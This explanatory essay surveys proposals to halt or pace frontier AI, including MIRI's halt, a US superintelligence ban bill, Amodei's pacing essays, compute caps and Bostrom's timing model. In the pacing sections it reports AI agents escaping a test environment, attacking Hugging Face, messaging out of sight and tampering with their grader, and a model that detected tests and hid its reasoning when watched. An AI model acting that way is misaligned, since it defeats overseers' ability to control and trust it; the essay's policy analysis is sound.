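Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter controls as support grows. Countries have usually approached arms control this way. The early steps would be easier to accept, but the stock of chips would keep growing in the meantime.

The halt would have no fixed end date. Possible conditions for ending it include an alignment field with years of successes, agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might also want answers to unemployment and concentrated power first. MIRI wants changes to the agreement to require only a few parties, so that it can adapt quickly. If the council's founding members, the United States and China, were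 still its only members, they could together raise the thresholds that everyone else was relying on.

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would have substantial drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might expose commercial or military secrets.

They also warn that the plan gets weaker with time. Once someone has trained a system that is dangerous to run or can substantially automate AI research, capping new training is no longer enough, and governments would have to control the use of existing models too. In September 2026, the American politicians Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar claimed in a press release that AI models had already shown they could automate research to build smarter AI. If that is true and the automation is substantial, a government that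 adopted MIRI's draft now would need more intrusive controls than MIRI proposed in 2025.

The AI Futures Project sketches a shutdown, Plan S, as a shorter alternative to *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments slow AI without stopping it. Plan S aims to gain decades of time. Its main weakness is that a global pause may eventually collapse, and the race would then resume with any better methods researchers had found in the meantime.

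A harsher version would destroy existing chips and dismantle the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country breaking the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They rejected this option so that people could keep using today's AI. Destroying the chips would make any hidden ones more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips, which would be a small competitor while many data centres exist, could be decisive if they were gone.

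### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Senator Sanders of Vermont and Representative Casar of Texas have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI below that level. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

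The pause in Sanders's AI bill would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to the bill's section-by-section summary, as reported by Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

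Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the pause or the ban, and compares this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, says prison would apply to policymaking staff and unaffiliated individuals who acted recklessly. Under the corporate penalty, a company would lose its charter and could forfeit its assets and intellectual property.

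The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in September. On 3 September it included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September a system had to exceed humans across most domains, according to the release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity. The change matters because the department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, and a prosecutor could have argued that the first definition covered chatbots already on sale.

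Scher and colleagues supply the figures for the two models below, and Live Trading News gives those for the European and Californian laws.

| Operations used in training | Rule or model at that level |
|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's agreement requires approval and monitoring above this |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's agreement prohibits training above this |
| 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B |
| 10²⁵ | The American bill pauses work from here up; the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk |
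| 10²⁶ | California's definition of a frontier model; reporting line in the revoked executive order of 2023 |

The bill's pause therefore starts at ten times MIRI's limit and would not cover a new model the size of DeepSeek-R1. It would also be easier to end, because it would last only until a department had staff and rules, whereas MIRI would wait until researchers had solved the alignment problem. Once the bill's pause ended, companies with charters could build more capable systems short of superintelligence. The bill's ban on superintelligence is stricter than MIRI's because it would remain even if scientists agreed that they could build it safely.

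Ending the pause this way gives the president considerable influence. A president who wanted faster AI could quickly fill the department with sympathetic officials and approve lenient rules. A Congress that refused to fund the department could prolong the pause indefinitely. The sponsors want knowledgeable scientists to advise the department, but advisers can't prevent either outcome.

The pause might also stop a company from training away a dangerous flaw it discovered in a paused model, unless the law made an exception. Live Trading News describes the pause as forbidding modification and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as well as new training.

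The bill would also limit only one country. It would make international agreements and export controls American policy, but the pause would start without waiting for other countries. If Scher and colleagues' estimate still holds, the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into the pause.

### The bill's prospects

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. By early November, the House version had 12 co-sponsors, all Democrats, and neither version had received a hearing or a vote, according to Live Trading News. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) also describes the bill as still in committee.

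The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes endorsements of the bill from two people in the industry, a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors also note that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards.

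The Los Angeles Times said in September, when Republicans controlled Congress, that the bill was unlikely to pass. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

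The bill's supporters would need a good number of Republican votes even if every Democrat voted for it. NBC News projected 54 Democratic senators, a majority, with two seats undecided, but ending a filibuster takes 60 votes and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The bill's 12 co-sponsors are a small share of House Democrats.

### Decades of inspection

An open-ended halt needs inspectors for as long as it lasts, and a government could turn their powers against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would concentrate AI infrastructure, monitor training runs and track researchers, all of which could help an authoritarian. They argue that continuing on the current path is worse, because a private company that built and controlled a superintelligence might give unrivalled power to one to ten people.

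That reply assumes that somebody can control a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts anyone will manage in time. It is most persuasive to readers who are more optimistic about alignment. If companies learn to control such a system, the concern shifts from the system toward its owners.

Scher and colleagues also point out that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. The surveillance example is not very reassuring, but the safeguards they suggest are more useful: narrow legal powers, openness about how officials use them, and shared control by several countries.

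Some of the checks would work better in some countries than in others. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret laboratory, for example, would need protection from the Chinese government. Under MIRI's plan, each country could also use its own intelligence services, but spying does little to build trust.

How intrusive a halt becomes depends largely on the ban on research. If training methods kept improving at their past rate, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and say it would be wrong to do so. They propose monitoring thousands or tens of thousands of specialists so that governments don't have to monitor everyone who owns a computer. That is a reasonable trade if the ban holds. If it gradually fails, some future government will have to choose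 between searching homes and giving up the halt, so the objection that a halt is too intrusive gets stronger the longer the halt lasts.

### What would keep running

Daily life under a halt would look much more like the present than like the low-technology futures that LIMITS researchers describe. People would keep their phones, video streaming and existing AI models. Tom's Guide notes that the American bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. MIRI's draft would not restrict a small company with a dozen H100s, but it would require a university with 40 to move most of them to a monitored site.

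During the halt, chip factories could stay open and companies could build more data centres to run today's models for more customers. Electricity use could therefore keep rising, and the halt would not relieve towns near data centres. By contrast, ADEME's frugal scenario for France keeps data centres' energy use flat.

The two groups would also treat efficient methods differently. A permacomputing enthusiast might welcome a way to train a capable general model on one old computer and a solar panel, but MIRI's inspectors would have to suppress it, because a government can enforce a compute cap only while dangerous systems need far more chips than one person could hide.

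## Pacing AI instead of stopping it

Many people who build AI share MIRI's fear of recursive self-improvement but want to control the speed of development instead of stopping it. Companies would keep training better systems, but slowly enough for safety research to keep up.

Pacing also goes further than ordinary safety regulation, which mostly governs products, because a pacing rule would apply inside the laboratory. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them, report incidents and protect them against hackers. *Pacing Frontier AI Models* (Huijts, 2026) argues that these rules generally don't cover internal research models.

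Pacing and halting AI can overlap. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four options for pacing AI in the United States, the first of which is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi points out that the signatories want to prepare for a slowdown and aren't asking for one now.

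SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, his Anthropic colleague Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI for the company Safe Superintelligence.

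The cautious wording makes the number of signatures hard to interpret. Someone who wants AI to advance at full speed this year could sign if they think a way to slow it might be useful later. The letter is better evidence that many insiders expect automated research to speed up AI development soon.

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that work without step-by-step supervision) had escaped from a locked test environment. They broke into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Sam Altman as a leading proponent of faster AI, but reports that the incident rattled him. He told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

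The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws didn't want to wait for the federal government. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

### Why Amodei wants time now

The best-known argument for pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), appeared eight days later, on 12 September. Amodei writes that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares trying to solve their alignment problems to studying human psychology through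 experiments on bacteria.

Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

Two developments persuaded Amodei that time was short. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the second was the Hugging Face attack. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, around 1,200 agents escaped and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and some tried to compromise the system grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to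 take over the whole internet.

He still rejects a pause. In a second essay, dated 30 November and quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he calls stopping AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

The first of these reasons counts much less against a pause that China joins than against an American pause that China ignores. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he wouldn't, his case rests on the benefits and on his belief that safety is achievable, and his real disagreement with MIRI is about that belief. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind about safety,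 but thezvi notes that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out it was wrong.

### Three steps, only one of them unilateral

Amodei's first step is to embed outside evaluators in each frontier company, as banking regulators sometimes do with supervisors in banks. The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and would check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish what they found. Anthropic could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely made it look bad.

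The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* reports that Amodei wants checkpoints tied to capabilities. For example, once a model can break out of the usual containment, it would have to pass certification before the company went further.

An agreement between competing AI companies to slow down looks a lot like a cartel. Holland & Knight warn that an American court could treat such an agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, may forbid. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei therefore wants the government to grant an antitrust exemption. European competition law raises a similar problem, although Huijts thinks companies may be able to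 discuss common safety standards if they don't keep new competitors out.

In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. One possibility is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the SALT treaties that limited nuclear missiles. He thinks such a limit is at the edge of what is possible, and he wants the United States to keep its lead in the meantime. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of another company's model.

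Infobae complains that Anthropic promised to do only one thing on its own, which was to let others watch. That fairly describes the September essay. But having inspectors already on site would make the later steps easier, since no company will slow down based only on a rival's word.

### Agreement from rivals, refusal from governments

Altman replied the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

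According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), President Trump asked on 14 September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Chinese reactions were also hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

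The companies' leaders backed a plan whose second and third steps need governments, and the two governments that matter most turned it down. The companies had also committed to little at that point, since Altman had promised to admit evaluators and Musk had promised nothing.

Amodei's November essay asks for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

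- Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or an outside body that it approves, tests and audits models, and the authorities can block training or use if the risk is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators get access close to that of employees.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency can extend the wait.
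- Safety and security standards rise with a model's capability, and the authorities can stop a model that falls short.

Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Anthropic had meanwhile postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

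### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Most pacing measures are input limits, safety gates or speed limits. The five principles include safety gates and a speed limit but no input limit, while the AI Futures Project's August options include all three.

An input limit restricts what goes into making better models, usually compute. One of the August options would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so if it used that compute to make its models more capable, it would be giving its discoveries away. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether each experiment really concerned safety.

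An input limit controls effort rather than results, so algorithmic progress weakens it. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the capabilities of frontier models regularly and adjust the percentages. Regulators would have to do this quickly and well, even though the companies know their own models much better.

A safety gate, such as Amodei's checkpoints, lets a company take the next step only after it has shown that a model meets some standard. A more ambitious gate is the maximum risk threshold, which the AI Futures Project considers the ideal system. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company was creating, and the government might require each company to keep its existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) below, say, 1% per month. A company could choose how to stay under the limit, for instance by using an AI design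 that was ten times less efficient but easier to control.

A company that kept its risk just under the limit of 1% a month would accumulate a total risk of about 11% over a year. Nobody knows how to measure such a risk to the nearest percentage point, or even to the nearest ten.

Safety gates depend on tests, and the tests are becoming less reliable as models improve. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model Astra. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. Testers can also read a model's written reasoning, but Astra wrote much less of it when told that someone was reading. The testers reported that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A mandatory gate would at least have forced somebody to decide whether a model can be released when its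 safety is unclear. Prohibiting release in such cases may turn the gate into a halt, while allowing it would mean the gate slows nobody down.

A speed limit sets a minimum time between steps. One example is Amodei's waiting period, which he compares to the control rod in a nuclear reactor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying out a shorter version, under which a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not help with research on future models for 14 days, except on safety work. The AI Futures Project tentatively suggested nine months.

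The length of the wait matters a great deal. Suppose training a new model took no time, so that only the wait held a company back.

| Wait before a model may help build the next | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |
| 9 months | 1 or 2 |

Training takes months, so a 14-day wait would barely slow a company today. It would matter only if AI systems made the rest of the cycle much shorter. A speed limit also doesn't cap the size of each step, because staff and older models can keep improving methods during the wait, and the company can put all of those improvements into the next training run. To enforce the rule, somebody would have to see what people inside the company use each model for, because an engineer would break the rule just by asking the new model to fix a bug in the training software.

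### Verified compute disclosures

The most detailed input limit is the plan that Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project published on 18 November. They argue that slowing AI development requires either reducing an input, such as chips or labour, or making companies use their inputs less efficiently. In both cases, a company could cheat by following the rule on some of its chips and hiding how it uses the rest. To rule this out, an outsider would have to account for all of the company's chips.

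A company would first log every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, on which kind of chip, for how long, and with what model and data. Because newer chips do more work per hour, the company would convert the hours into a common unit. If a new chip did the work of two and a half H100s, for example, 1,000 hours on it would count as 2,500 H100-hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

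Only after that would compute move. In full, Larsen and Dean's illustration looks like this:

| Use of the company's compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to increase capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't increase capabilities, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100%, presumably because Larsen and Dean have a separate category for customer traffic that a company later uses as training data. Without that category, a company could classify its data collection as customer service.

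Compute for research that doesn't increase capabilities nearly triples, and the company has far more to sell. This is a large part of the plan's appeal to people who reject a pause. The company can earn revenue from chips that it would switch off in a pause, if customers want that much more of its existing models.

The hardest part is deciding which work the cap covers. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. For example, a training method that taught a model to admit its mistakes would fall under the cap if it also made the model a better programmer. This rule closes an obvious loophole but also restricts some good safety research. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact line matters little as long as no company can use the exempt category for work that greatly increases capabilities.

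Disclosure might be useful even without a cap. At present, a company that says it has slowed down can't prove it. Audited figures would let its rivals check the claim, and they might slow down too if the danger became more obvious.

### Where a year's delay would come from

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. The cap is stricter than their own example, which leaves 20% of compute for capabilities once the customer data is included.

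The start date and the level of the cap are stated assumptions. The date is demanding because it came about six weeks after publication, and in that time companies would have had to build the logs, hire auditors and agree to the cap. The estimate also depends on an intelligence explosion coming, since otherwise there is nothing to delay, and on compute being the bottleneck in research. If the bottleneck is good ideas, taking chips away slows research less. The auditors also have to catch disguised research, and the cap has to cover every company near the frontier, or the delay lasts only until an uncapped company sets off the explosion.

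A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also weakens as companies buy more chips. Suppose a company has to cut that share from 64% to 15%. Once its total compute has grown a little more than fourfold, 15% of the new total equals 64% of the old one. If its compute grew fourfold every year, the cap would delay its research by about a year. This growth rate is invented, and the calculation ignores algorithmic progress and the work that AI systems do themselves, but it shows why a fixed percentage delays research rather than limiting it permanently.

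Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI systems from taking over. They want governments to use that year to adopt a more durable policy, either MIRI's shutdown or their own group's Plan A.

### A deal that lasts until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the plan that the AI Futures Project recommends, is the fullest description of a paced world. In its scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and it arrives in 2040.

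The economy changes greatly during the ten years. By the mid-2030s it roughly doubles in size each year, a rate that would make it about 32 times as large in five years, and only 8% of Americans hold paid work. Even with a slowdown, this world would be barely recognisable to people today, and they would have to decide how to share out income when very few people earn wages.

Plan A also slows AI in an unusual way, with governments trying to suppress algorithmic progress while data centres keep multiplying. Most of the improvement in AI therefore comes from additional chips rather than new methods, and inspectors can count only the chips. Researchers must make their ideas public.

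One reader objected strongly to that last rule in the discussion under the group's announcement. He expects researchers to eventually discover a far more efficient learning method, perhaps one that runs on modest hardware, and publishing it would give everyone access. He wants governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as the United States has long done with military radar. Kokotajlo's group replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety claims. Another commenter argued that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the efficient method, each could secretly run superintelligent systems on a small number of chips, and neither could check on the other.

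A third reader would do the opposite of Plan A, heavily restricting the supply of compute and letting algorithms improve. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. The group isn't firmly committed to its main plan, and says that Plan S, the shutdown, might be better.

### A fast economy and a slow frontier

Plan A and the ecological tradition would both impose limits, but on different things. Herman Daly's steady-state economy keeps the flow of materials constant. It is hard to see how an economy that doubles every year could do the same, even if much of its output is software and research. In ADEME's frugal scenario for France, the energy use of data centres stays flat, whereas Plan A relies on building more data centres.

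Advocates of pacing want researchers to learn how to control very capable AI systems before anyone builds them. If that happened tomorrow, most of these advocates would have no further reason to go slowly. LIMITS researchers, who want ecological limits on computing, would still object to the total electricity, mining and discarded chips that the world's computers involve.

Larsen and Dean's plan wouldn't help a town next to a data centre either, because it wouldn't switch off any chips. A reader of Illich might be more troubled by the figure of 8% of Americans with jobs, because it suggests a society in which a tool does most of what people used to do for one another.

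### Too little for some critics

Representative Casar answered Amodei's November essay by saying that laws are better than blog posts, and that the law should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Senator Sanders had already said that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes. This comparison assumes that everyone knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. Amodei would say that AI development can continue safely if it slows down.

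Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement, in which no human takes part. But Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says Amodei's rules would let companies get dangerously close to it and would not stop progress from becoming much faster than it is now. The length of the waiting period supports his argument, because a company could obey a 90-day limit and still build four generations of models a year, which would be very fast.

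Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object to gates in particular. They expect case-by-case approval to produce "safety-washing", in which companies carry on as before with official approval, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. Companies' treatment of embedded evaluators gives some support to this worry. According to thezvi, companies have let them in but haven't given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

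Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic means it. He says the company's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. That is nearly the opposite of what Amodei asks for. Bullock proposes testing Anthropic's sincerity by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

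### Incumbents and rivals

Other critics think pacing would do too much and benefit the wrong people. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, argues that established firms would get to write the rules and shut everyone else out, because only companies with "armies of lawyers" could follow them. He also asks who will supervise the officials with the power to switch a model off. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

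Amodei's principles would exempt a company like Argil while it stayed well behind the frontier. They would apply once it became a serious competitor, when the cost of audits and evaluators might discourage it most.

Whether pacing favours the leaders also depends on the type of measure. Under a 15% cap, a company with twice as many chips as its rival can still do twice as much research, so the cap preserves its lead. A safety gate favours companies that can afford the paperwork. A speed limit that applies only to models that advance the frontier, like Anthropic's 14-day trial, works against the leader, because its rivals can keep going while it waits. Le Pogam's criticism therefore applies most strongly to safety gates, several of which Anthropic has asked for.

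The same effect worries people who think pacing would help China. Amodei writes in his November essay that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a cap delayed American companies by a year and China adopted no limit of its own, that lead would be gone.

The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they distil American models and steal American methods, and would have less to copy. This may be true while they are behind, but it won't be once they have caught up, which is one reason the group wants to turn domestic pacing into an international agreement as early as possible.

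## The case that delay costs more than it saves

Le Pogam and other critics of pacing object mainly to who would write the rules. Other opponents of limits object to delay itself, because people stay poor, fall ill and die while they wait for better technology. These opponents make separate arguments about economic growth, the lives of people alive today, and the very long-term future. The three arguments lead to different conclusions about a temporary limit, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

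### Growth and health

Andreessen (2023) makes the boldest version of the growth argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He says that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resource use has sharp physical and political limits, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. Without growth, he expects people to fight over a fixed stock of goods.

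According to the manifesto, technology makes people better off mainly by lowering prices. When a factory makes more from the same inputs, its goods get cheaper, and the people who buy them have money left for other things. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, and the rest goes to society. If AI follows that pattern, a limit aimed at a few AI companies would mostly hurt their customers.

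Even a small slowdown in growth has a large effect over decades. If incomes grow by 2% a year, they are 2.7 times as high after 50 years. At 1% a year they are only 1.6 times as high, which leaves people about 39% poorer than they would have been at 2%. In a poor country, the lost income can mean less access to clean water and hospitals.

Andreessen expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls such preventable deaths a form of murder. The victims of delay are easy to overlook, though the accusation of murder is overblown. If regulators hold up a drug that would have saved 100,000 people, nobody can identify those people. People harmed by a dangerous drug can be identified and can sue, so regulators have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. Andreessen's example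 of excessive caution is nuclear power. President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States never built them.

The weak point is the word "any", because the next AI system could do more harm than good even if technology as a whole has done far more good than harm. If a system would help someone create a deadly virus, slowing it down would save lives. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* calls Andreessen's target a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology in the abstract. Andreessen also lists "existential risk" among the ideas that demoralise society, but doesn't discuss how large the risk might be.

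The harm a limit does also depends on what it stops. MIRI's halt would still allow today's models and AI for specific purposes, and Larsen and Dean's cap would leave more computing power for customers. Many of the benefits Andreessen describes could therefore keep spreading under either plan, but any cure that only a much more capable system could find would come later.

### Well-being without growth

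Supporters of degrowth, which the manifesto names as an enemy, answer that people in rich countries can live better without a growing economy. They can draw on Herman Daly's idea of development without growth. A quieter street or a better treatment for arthritis can improve life without making the economy larger. Bostrom (2003), who wants humanity to settle other galaxies, also lends support in *Astronomical Waste*. He observes that extra material resources do much less for people once they have met their basic needs, and that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means.

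Andreessen thinks technology will let people keep doing more with less. He points out that US carbon emissions per person are lower than they were a century ago. But the climate responds to total emissions, and the US population has roughly tripled in that time. LIMITS researchers argue that the rebound effect can also cancel savings from efficiency.

The two sides agree more about poor countries, where Nardi and her LIMITS colleagues also want to leave room for growth. In rich countries, the ecological answer works better for larger cars and sharper video than for medicine. A country with a fixed amount of computing could still search for new drugs, but if the search needed ten times as much computing, other users would have to give some up. The country would need a way to decide which uses come first. If it sold computing to the highest bidder, advertisers might outbid medical researchers.

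### Forty years against 1,400

The most careful version of the argument about people now alive is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, a person would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

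Let *P* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. With probability 1 − *P*, people get 1,400 years, and otherwise they get none. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *P* > 0.029, so *P* has to be below about 97%.

This figure is so high mostly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the tolerable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also accounts for quality of life. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, even those 20 extra years would justify a risk of up to 67%.

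The tolerable risk also falls sharply for people who care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's medium case, an average remaining life of 40 years is worth about 18 years today, and one of 1,400 years is worth about 33. The tolerable risk then drops from 97% to 44%.

### The best date to launch

Humanity could also launch later, after safety researchers have reduced the risk. The cost of waiting is that some people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year, so that a 5% improvement takes a risk of 50% down to 47.5%. He then finds the waiting time *T* that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy:

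*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today, and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, or −ln(0.95) for a 5% yearly improvement. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ after it (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

The formula has a simple consequence. Whatever the risk is today, people should wait until it has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), and launch immediately if it is already lower. Working this out for several rates of progress gives the following results:

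| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The 5% row shows why waiting stops being worthwhile. When the risk is 32%, another year of safety work reduces it by about 1.6 percentage points. In the same year, 2.5% of people die and lose their 68% chance of a very long life, a loss of about 1.7 points. The waits are longest when progress is moderate. When progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and when it is very slow, they achieve too little to justify the deaths during the wait.

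If the chance of AI killing everyone started at 50% and fell each year by 5% of its previous level, the world would launch after nine years with that chance still nearly one in three.

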